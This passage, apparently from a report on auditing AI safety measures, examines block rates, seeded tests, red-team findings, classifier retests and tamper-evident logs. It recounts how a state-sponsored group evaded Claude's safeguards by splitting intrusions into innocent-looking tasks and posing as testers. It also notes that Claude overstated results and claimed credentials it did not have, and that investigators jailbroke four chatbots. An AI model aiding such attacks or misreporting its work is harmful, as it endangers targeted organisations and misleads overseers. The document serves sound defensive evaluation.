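The insurer's block rate gets closer to 100 per cent as it misses more of the successful attacks. If it discovers none, the dashboard will show 100 per cent even if the safeguards stop only one attack in a hundred. A dashboard that counts an attack only when a filter stops it will always show 100 per cent.

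This also penalises better detection. If the insurer hires an analyst who finds 10 of the 20 hidden successes, its block rate falls from 100 to 89 per cent, although the assistant is no weaker.

A plain count avoids the false percentage but lacks a denominator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. This is evidence that OpenAI looks for abuse and acts on it, but it doesn't show whether the company disrupted most of the active networks or a small fraction.

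### What 5,095 blocks contain

The list of blocked requests has the opposite problem, because most of its entries may not be attacks. Suppose a larger service receives 1,000,000 requests in a month, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of everything else. The dashboard shows about 5,095 blocks, made up of 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests. Fewer than 2 per cent of the blocks are attacks, so reporting "5,095 attacks blocked" would overstate the true number more than fiftyfold.

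The filter in this example is a good one. The false refusals dominate because legitimate requests outnumber attacks by 10,000 to 1. For the same reason, the total reveals very little about how well the filter works:

| What changes | Attacks | Total blocks | Attacks among the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5,095 | 95 |
| The filter catches only half of all attacks | 100 | 5,050 | 50 |
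| Attacks double | 200 | 5,189 | 190 |
| A stricter filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of other requests | 100 | 10,098 | 99 |
| One user makes 5,000 more attempts | 5,100 | 9,845 | 4,845 |

If the filter lost almost half its ability to catch attacks, the total would fall by less than 1 per cent, and ordinary monthly variation would hide the change. If attacks doubled, the change would be nearly as hard to see. When the total jumps, as in the last two rows, an executive may hear that attacks have doubled, even though in one case the number of attacks has not changed and in the other one person caused the jump.

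The operator can usually find out which explanation is right. Grouping the blocks by account reveals a persistent user, unless that user has many accounts. If the rise began on the day of a filter update and is spread over thousands of accounts, the filter is the likelier cause. Running a saved sample of last month's requests through both versions of the filter will confirm it. Someone should also read the blocked requests. At a minute each, 5,095 of them would take one person about 85 hours.

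Too many false alarms can also make people ignore real ones, so a log may count an attack as detected even though no one noticed the warning. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on test attacks against American weapon systems. Intrusion detection software correctly identified the attackers, but its status "was always 'red'", according to the report as quoted by WRAL. Operators were so used to warnings that they did not notice the ones about a simulated breach, according to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018).

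### An attack made of ordinary requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the most important steps.

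The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security professionals send similar requests every day, so a filter that checked one request at a time would often have been right to allow them, given the information available to it. The tasks were harmful because of their sequence and because the targets had not agreed to a test.

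Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Monitoring behaviour over time therefore exposed a campaign that blocking single requests had not stopped, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

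Anthropic didn't publish when the campaign began or how many requests its safeguards blocked, so outsiders can't work out how long the group went unnoticed or what the block rate was. The rate could also depend heavily on when it was calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group sent 50,000 requests and the filter blocked 500. Before the campaign was discovered, a dashboard would have shown 500 attacks, all of them blocked. Afterwards, a corrected dashboard would show 50,000 attacks for the same period and a block rate of 1 per cent. A company that doesn't restate old figures would keep reporting 100 per cent.

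Counting the targets breached doesn't establish how well the safeguards worked either. Most of the 30 organisations apparently avoided a breach, but this may have been because of their own defences or Claude's mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. A transcript in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one took place.

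Users exaggerate in logs of live traffic too. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation whose internal reports seemed to inflate its effectiveness. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the operation's invented bylines in about a dozen outlets. Those articles are much better evidence of its reach than anything the operators wrote to ChatGPT.

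### How developers select their cases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish regular threat reports, which are the best public source on how people misuse AI models in practice, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". The report shows what some attackers do, but not how common each kind of attack is.

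The same report states that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred models that were easier to use, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers. Detected cases alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Larger samples have a similar weakness. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. They conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, and note that requests for help inside a victim's network became more common. But they concede that better detection may have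 contributed to the rise.

The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify the attacker's techniques, so a careful attacker who revealed little was less likely to be in the sample. It is good evidence about what these 832 account holders did, but weaker evidence that the number of such attackers is growing, because it contains no estimate of how many Anthropic did not catch.

Its most useful finding for log reviewers is that the most dangerous attackers may look ordinary. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. A security team that ranks accounts by the number of alerts they set off could easily place an amateur above a state-sponsored group.

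One company's log may also contain only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. If an attacker asks one model for harmless-looking research and another for the harmful part, the first model's company has nothing to block.

### What live logs do well

Logs of live traffic can show attacks missing from a test suite, which contains only those its designers thought of. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware already in active use that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. Logs can also show how quickly a method spreads. In November 2025, Anthropic presented GTG-1002's largely automated attacks as a first. By September 2026, it had found the same operating model among every class of attacker it investigated, from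 state services to lone individuals.

Live logs also let providers recognise returning users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Each request might have looked trivial without the operation's history.

A sudden change in the block rate after an update is another useful signal. If the insurer's filter usually stops 0.5 per cent of messages but stops only 0.2 per cent the day after the supplier changes the model, the engineers have good reason to investigate. They can't tell from the drop alone whether the update removed false refusals or weakened the filter, but rerunning the scripted suite should help them find out.

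Even false refusals can help an auditor check whether a safeguard was running. The larger service's filter makes about 170 blocks a day, about 167 of them false refusals. A day with no blocks would almost certainly mean that the filter was off or the logging had failed. A steady 170 a day shows that the filter was running but not that it was catching attacks, since it would still make about 167 blocks a day if it caught none.

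### Estimating the attacks that got through

#### Seeded attacks

The operator can restore part of the missing denominator by sending test attacks of its own through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who review alerts. Suppose the larger service seeds its traffic with 200 attacks and the filter stops 190. The estimated catch rate is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 91 to 98 per cent. If reviewers have confirmed 95 real attacks among the blocked requests, the total number of real attacks is probably around

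95 / 0.95 = 100

which leaves about 5 that got through. The log must label the seeded attacks so that nobody later counts them as real ones.

The estimate assumes the seeded attacks are as hard to catch as real ones. If real attackers disguise their attacks better and the filter stops only half of them, the 95 confirmed blocks would imply 190 attacks, with 95 successes instead of 5. The operator should therefore include recent methods and whole campaigns among the seeds. The insurer could also plant an invented customer in its database and have testers ask for that customer's address. Any answer containing the address is a disclosure, which a simple rule can detect without an AI judge.

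In spring 2026, GAO ran something close to a seeded test from outside, without telling the AI companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that its investigators asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help planning violent attacks. Safeguards reacted on all four services, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each service in less than 12 hours.

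The companies' own records of this test could look reassuring, although GAO counts the campaign as a success. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts into three roughly equal groups: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something safer. By that count, every prompt that needed a safeguard triggered one. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that his team still got the information it was after. OpenAI acknowledged that three ChatGPT responses fell short of its policies, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the company reviewed 325 responses. If the three were among those 325, less than 1 per cent of the responses failed.

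The test is good evidence that a patient user could defeat the safeguards of that time, but not of how often this happens. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO accepted Anthropic's points that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how far someone could get without AI.

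IBTimes UK reports that one service suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, and that two others removed parts of chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Only the companies can determine from their logs when their monitoring first flagged the accounts, if it did. For a campaign that gets past the filters, the time until someone notices is probably a more useful measure than the share of messages blocked.

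#### Sampled review

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the requests that the safeguards let through. This works for common failures but is impractical for rare ones. In the example above, 5 of the roughly 995,000 requests let through are attacks. Reviewers would have to read about 45 per cent of the requests, or some 448,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one attack. If they read 3,000 and found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the attack rate, so the safeguards could still have missed almost 1,000 attacks.

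A better plan is to sample suspicious traffic more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose the filter scores every request, and 10,000 requests score just below the threshold for blocking. If reviewers read 2,000 of these and find one attack, they can estimate that the group contains about five. They still need a sample from the rest, because an attacker like GTG-1002 sends requests that look ordinary and score low. To catch such attackers, reviewers should read everything an account did over several days, since a single request may contain nothing suspicious.

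#### Reports from outside

Victims, researchers and other companies sometimes notice attacks that the operator missed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its misuse investigators, lists intelligence partners and public information among their sources of leads. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines data from Gemini models with the experience of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A victim's computers may hold traces of an attack that looked harmless in the AI supplier's log.

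Comparing two lists of abusive accounts gives a rough estimate of how many accounts both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose the operator's monitoring finds 40 abusive accounts, outsiders report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The monitoring found half of the accounts that outsiders reported. If it also found half of all abusive accounts, there are 80 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both missed about 30. This estimate is probably too low, because careless attackers are likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither.

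### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

All of these methods require stored conversations, and the insurer's customers write to its assistant about injuries, debts and family disputes. European Union data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for a stated purpose. Even where the law allows longer storage, a large archive of private messages is an attractive target for thieves.

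Deleting messages quickly limits that danger but also destroys evidence. In one case in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that criminals had used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a supplier deletes conversations after 30 days, and the owner of such a key reports the theft two weeks after the last misuse, the records of the first five days of the attack will already be gone.

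If the insurer keeps flagged conversations for longer and deletes the rest, it will lose the attacks that the safeguards missed, and the block rate calculated from the remaining records will again be near 100 per cent. It could instead keep a small random sample of unflagged conversations, with names and addresses removed, and allow only a few reviewers to read it. For all other traffic, it could keep the time, an account code, the filter version and the verdict. These fields are enough to spot a persistent user or a filter that was off, but not to judge whether an answer was harmful.

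Software can reduce how much people have to read. Anthropic has looked for patterns of misuse using Clio, its tool for analysing large numbers of conversations, together with a method that builds summaries of summaries. Investigators can then read only the conversations that seem to need it. The summarising software can miss things, so the operator should check it with seeded attacks too. If the insurer's contract forbids the supplier to store any conversations, the supplier can't do this review, and the insurer has to do it with its own records.

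## What mitigation notes and retests show

A usable mitigation note lets a reader follow one finding from its cause to a decision about whatever risk remains. The insurer's note on the March leak could look like this in full:

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Attempt 14: the assistant told a stranger that a named person has an open claim |
| Cause | No instruction forbade confirming that someone is a customer, and the output filter had no rule against it |
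| Severity | Medium; a reviewer raised it from low on 6 March |
| Owner | The head of online claims |
| Change | A new line in the system prompt and a new rule in the output filter |
| Version | System prompt 13, with the identifiers of the model and both filters |
| Retest | No disclosures in 20 replays and 30 reworded versions; 4 false refusals in 200 ordinary questions |
| Remaining risk | Nobody has tested the fix in other languages |
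| Decision | Release the fix; the owner accepts the language risk until 30 April, when testers will try Polish |

Misdiagnosing a failure can lead to a fix that doesn't work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a report that seemed to show a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's filters. The filter had flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after each flag, so retraining the filter would not have helped.

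The first assessment of severity can be wrong too, so a note that ends there may record an exploitable flaw as harmless. In July 2025, experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the experts initially thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. The experts then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time.

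The version field matters because users may get a different configuration from the one that passed the retest. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. A mitigation note on this case could list the updates, but it would have to mark UK AISI's final retest as not completed.

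### Replays, variants and fresh campaigns

The easiest retest is to replay the logged attack. A model's answers vary, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time without any fix. If the March conversation produced the leak only 5 per cent of the time, 20 replays on the unrepaired assistant would have a 36 per cent chance of producing no leak. The insurer should therefore replay the attack on the old version as well. If it works in 10 of 20 replays on the old version and none of 20 on the new one, the fix is the likely reason. Even then, 20 replays without a leak only rule out a remaining success rate above about 14 per cent for that one conversation.

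Trying variants of the attack shows whether the fix covers the weakness or just the logged wording. Engineers must not have used those variants to build the fix, or the test will only show that it covers cases they had already seen. Sharma and colleagues handled this well in an automated test by setting aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from their filters' training data. A clean result on such a set supports a claim about similar attacks, but not about methods that nobody thought to include.

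The hardest of these retests to pass is a new campaign by testers who know what was fixed. A tester who knows that the insurer's assistant may no longer confirm a customer's name can look for other ways to get the same information, such as asking it to correct a misspelt policy number. If several skilled testers fail after succeeding on a positive control, the insurer has good evidence that the fix is hard to get around.

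### Thirty repairs and no measurable improvement

In the insurer's larger test, 30 attempts succeeded, covering 12 of the 100 goals. Suppose the engineers patch the assistant, and it then blocks all 30 logged attacks every time the testers replay them. The insurer can truthfully report that it has fixed every known attack.

The testers then draw a fresh set of 100 goals, independently but from the same pool, and make ten attempts at each with the same judge. This time they break 8 goals. To check whether the drop from 12 to 8 could be chance, they divide the difference by its standard error:

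z = (0.12 − 0.08) / √[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.94

The 0.10 is the share of goals broken across both tests. By convention, a difference is statistically significant only if z is at least 1.96. If the patch had no effect on fresh goals, a gap of 4 percentage points or more in either direction would occur about 35 per cent of the time. The data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 12 percentage points to a deterioration of 4.

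The note therefore shows that the insurer repaired the known cases, but not whether the patch made the assistant as a whole safer. With only 100 goals in each test, the number of broken goals would have had to fall to 4 or fewer for the drop to be statistically significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true drop from 12 to 8 per cent, the testers would need about 880 goals per test.

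Attacking the old and new versions with the same fresh goals is more efficient. Suppose the old version fails on 12 of them and the new one on 8 of those 12. Four results have changed, all for the better. If four results changed by chance alone, they would all change in the same direction one time in eight. This is still inconclusive, but two more improved results would reduce that probability to about 3 per cent.

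### Constitutional Classifiers, before and after

Anthropic has published enough about one family of safeguards, its Constitutional Classifiers, to compare all three kinds of retest. These are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The 2025 results are easy to misread because they come from different systems.

In the best-known test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But Sharma and colleagues had made the prototype so strict that it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

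They then built an improved version for chemical weapons, which increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent mentioned earlier was measured on this version, using synthetic attacks. A summary that puts "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" next to "0.38 per cent more refusals" combines results from two different versions.

The 86 per cent also depends on the choice of attacks. Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. When they replayed a sample of the participants' own queries, the success rate without classifiers was only about 14 per cent, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The rate was 0.5 per cent with the prototype's classifiers and lower with classifiers built by the improved method. Sharma and colleagues caution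 that the participants had never targeted the improved classifiers, so the replay may overstate how well those classifiers work.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, reports the results of a public challenge held in February 2025. The 339 people who had some success spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

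Participants had advantages that real attackers lack. They received automated grades showing how well each answer had worked, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated its defences. Even so, a reader could not have predicted from the 95 per cent block rate on synthetic attacks alone that a week of public testing would break the classifiers.

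The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of finding a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The prototype's results support him, since nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, although the headline result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

#### The 2026 successor

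*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that obtain answers to more than five of eight questions. Further testing had shown that attackers could scatter a request across harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The old filters checked questions and answers separately. To address the cause and not just the logged attacks, Anthropic built a classifier that reads both together.

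That classifier took a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic added a first check that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger model. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Per 100,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
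| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate after about 1,736 hours of testing, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final version were as easy to break as the rebuilt first generation, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15 per cent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a lead that large over the rebuilt first generation less than 5 per cent of the time. The new designs as a group are therefore probably harder to break, but there is only weak evidence that the final one is the best of them.

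Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats each query as independent when one person may have sent thousands. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and shifting the rewards towards universal attacks. The rubrics should have made high-risk vulnerabilities easier to find, while lower pay for partial success could have led people to report fewer of them.

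No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The vulnerability rate excludes these discoveries. A reader who wants to know whether anyone has broken a system therefore needs results from every tester, not just those in the official count.

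False-refusal rates also need a common baseline. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". That drop is relative to the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, the drop is about 32 per cent. The final version also refuses more than either of the intermediate systems.

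### Repairs after outside testing

From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further.

Software fixes and retrained classifiers call for different retests. Some software flaws let harmful inputs or outputs bypass moderation. An engineer can fix such a flaw and check that every message now goes through the filter. A retrained classifier still makes errors, so testers have to estimate how often it fails on attacks that were not in its training data.

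According to OpenAI, the Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led to a ban for an ordinary user. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, which helped them find weaknesses faster than an outsider could. Because they attacked each new version repeatedly, the claim of improvement is more credible than if they had only replayed old attacks. But the public account doesn't include success rates from before and after.

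A model can remain vulnerable after its developer has fixed every reported attack. According to a summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 documentation on the website of Penligent, a security vendor, UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Microsoft's similar experience with its older Phi-3 models as evidence that models are still open to new attacks after several rounds of "break-fix".

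One response is to keep searching for attacks after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent so that engineers can patch the vulnerabilities. This makes new attacks much easier to find, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting their safeguards to those tests. They also recommend regular red-teaming campaigns by people.

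### Closure rates and time to fix

Managers often want one number for how well a company deals with its findings, such as the closure rate or time to fix. The closure rate is the share of findings the company has marked as resolved, and time to fix is usually the average number of days this took. Teams score better on both if they do the easy work first.

Suppose the insurer has 50 findings, 45 trivial and 5 severe. A team that fixes only the 45 trivial ones has a closure rate of 90 per cent, but every severe weakness stays open. A team that fixes the 5 severe ones and 20 trivial ones has a closure rate of 50 per cent.

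Average time to fix has a similar flaw because it excludes open findings. If each trivial repair took two days, the first team's average is two days while the severe findings remain open. When the team closes them after 120 days, the average rises to almost 14, so the figure gets worse just as the insurer fixes its most serious problems. Reporting each severity level separately, along with the age of the oldest open finding, avoids this.

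Companies can also close findings without fixing anything, by accepting the risk or lowering the severity. That may be reasonable, but readers should be able to see how many findings were closed this way. Duplicates can distort the closure rate too. If the insurer's 30 successful attempts had only three causes, three changes could close all 30 entries, so counting causes would more fairly reflect the work done.

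When repairs are quick, it matters which date the repair time is counted from. SecurityWeek describes AgentForger, a flaw that could let an attacker email instructions to a hidden AI agent. The security company Zenity reported it to OpenAI, which accepted the report within a day. The article says OpenAI fixed the flaw within three days, but it also dates the disclosure to 4 June and the fix to 8 June. These statements are consistent if the three days are counted from acceptance. A company that took weeks to accept a report could still claim a very short repair time by counting this way.

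OpenAI fixed the two flaws CAISI reported within one business day. That is good evidence that it can respond quickly to a serious report, but it doesn't show whether the repairs hold. A narrow rule that blocks one wording takes less time than a change to the underlying design. To check, the insurer could have testers retry a random sample of closed findings three months later, with new variants, and report how many work again.

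### Long lists and empty lists

A company with an empty list of red-team findings may simply have tested less than one with a long list. Companies may still hesitate to show a long list to a customer or regulator, because a competitor with an empty one will look safer. VentureBeat reports that when OpenAI prepared ChatGPT Agent for release, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the problems before launch, so the testing that added to its list of findings also improved the product.

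Anthropic's figures show the same effect. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version and two in the system before it, but they sent the two-stage version two and a half times as many queries, so the rate per query was about the same. Automation makes raw counts even harder to compare. Dheekonda and colleagues' software can do in hours what used to take testers weeks, so a list of vulnerabilities may grow even though the system has not changed.

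Harder testing can produce a long list of findings, but a badly protected system will too. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent, and how they performed on a positive control. If executives judge a security team by the number of findings alone, the team can improve its record by testing less. A campaign of 695,000 queries found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's rebuilt first generation. At that rate, a campaign of 10,000 queries would find none about 83 per cent of the time.

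## When an auditor can rely on the record

An auditor has to decide how far to trust the insurer's log before drawing conclusions from it. Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices and ledgers, and their profession has written rules for it. Those rules don't bind people who audit AI systems, but they are useful because in both cases the company under audit produces most of the evidence.

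### Three tests of evidence

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, requires evidence to be relevant, reliable and sufficient.

Relevance depends on what a procedure tests, when, and in how much detail. The insurer's March log is relevant to whether the March version gave out customers' addresses, but it provides little evidence about a version released in June. A company-wide total of blocked attacks is not detailed enough to support a claim about one assistant.

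Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source, is an original rather than a copy, and is gathered directly by the auditor. A percentage on the insurer's slide is weak in all three respects. A raw log that the auditor exports from the testing software is better, and a test that the auditor runs is better still. If the company produced the information, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. A manager's assurance that the testers logged everything is not sufficient.

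Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. Riskier claims need more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed. But the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. If the insurer's judge misses a fifth of all disclosures, scoring another 9,000 attempts with the same judge will make the figure more precise without correcting the error.

*Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (IAASB, 2026) proposes stronger requirements in international standards for assessing the relevance and reliability of audit evidence. The IAASB, which writes those standards, prefers general principles to rules for particular technologies, so the new text is unlikely to cover AI logs specifically. The board is accepting comments on the proposal until 15 December 2026.

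### How a log can mislead

A log can mislead an auditor even if every entry is true, most simply by leaving out runs. Suppose the insurer's testers ran five campaigns, one of which obtained an address, and the log contains only the other four. The auditor would wrongly conclude that no campaign had succeeded.

Logging only the best configuration can also inflate the block rate. Suppose the testers try ten system prompts on 100 goals each, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance of achieving each goal under every prompt. The chance that attackers will achieve two goals or fewer under at least one prompt is about 72 per cent. If the insurer logs only that prompt's results, it can report a block rate of 98 per cent or more, although the true rate is 95 per cent. A fresh test of the chosen prompt would correct this.

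The log may also describe a version that customers never used. To check, the auditor can compare the log's identifiers for the model, system prompt and filters with those in the deployment records. A label such as "latest" is not enough, since the supplier can change which model it refers to.

A misconfigured test can produce a good result by accident. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons in writing before it answers, so the benchmark recorded empty answers. Correcting the settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. These benchmarks tested skill, so empty answers counted as wrong. In a jailbreak test, empty answers could count as blocks, as the timeouts did in the insurer's test, and produce an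 almost perfect block rate.

Edited verdicts are harder to assess, because reviewers often have good reasons to change them, as the insurer's reviewer did with attempt 14. The auditor should check who made each change and in which direction. If reviewers changed 40 verdicts from "success" to "blocked" and none the other way, someone else should judge those 40 attempts again without seeing the earlier verdicts.

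### What a hash chain proves

Some logs use a hash chain to reveal later changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find a different text that produces the same one. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. The software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS. Three entries from the insurer's log might look like this, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

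| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March: attempt 14, judge's verdict "blocked" | GENESIS | 4f1a |
| 2 | 6 March: reviewer changes the verdict on attempt 14 to "partial" | 4f1a | b27c |
| 3 | 9 March: retest of the fix, no disclosures | b27c | 90de |

To check the chain, a program combines GENESIS with the content of entry 1 and should get 4f1a. It then combines 4f1a with entry 2 to get b27c, and b27c with entry 3 to get 90de. If any result differs from the stored hash, the program reports where the first mismatch is.

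Suppose an employee later rewrites entry 2 so that the reviewer appears to confirm "blocked". The new text hashes to e615 instead of b27c, so the program reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e615, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still refers to b27c. If the employee then updates entry 3 and gives it the new hash 3c08, the chain is consistent again.

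Anyone who controls the storage can rebuild the chain this way, as *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges. The insurer can guard against this by giving the last hash, 90de, to an outside party on 9 March. An auditor who later finds that entry 3 has the hash 3c08 will know that someone changed the log. The outside copy also lets the auditor detect deletion of the last entry, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

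With that outside copy, the chain is strong evidence that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since 9 March. It doesn't show that the testers logged everything, because a successful campaign they never recorded would leave no gap in the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a more elaborate system of this kind, excludes completeness from its goals. The chain also doesn't show that the verdicts are right, and it would have preserved the wrong verdict on attempt 14 if no reviewer had looked at that attempt.

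### Finding missing entries

To find missing entries, the auditor needs a record that the insurer's testers did not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes this a condition for accepting that a log of an AI agent's actions is complete, and the same reasoning applies to test logs.

In the insurer's larger test, the log shows 100 attempts that got past the input filter and reached the supplier's model. Suppose the supplier's own records show 340 requests from the test account during that period. The log could then be missing up to 240 attempts, though some of the extra requests may be automatic retries. The auditor should also check that each of the 100 logged attempts has a matching request, because an attempt without one may be made up. Neither check reveals tests run from an account the auditor doesn't know about.

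Zhao recommends settling the exact claim before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our assistant is secure" is too vague to audit. An auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. For example, the insurer could claim that, under version 3 of its rubric, no test campaign against system prompt 12 in March obtained another customer's address.

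One authenticated success would contradict the claim that no red-team campaign succeeded, even if half the log were missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the log covers every campaign. Without that evidence, and with no success on record, the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true and should say which record is missing.

### Repeating the work

In auditing, reperformance means independently repeating a procedure that the company's staff has already carried out. Berriche and colleagues distinguish two ways to reperform AI tests.

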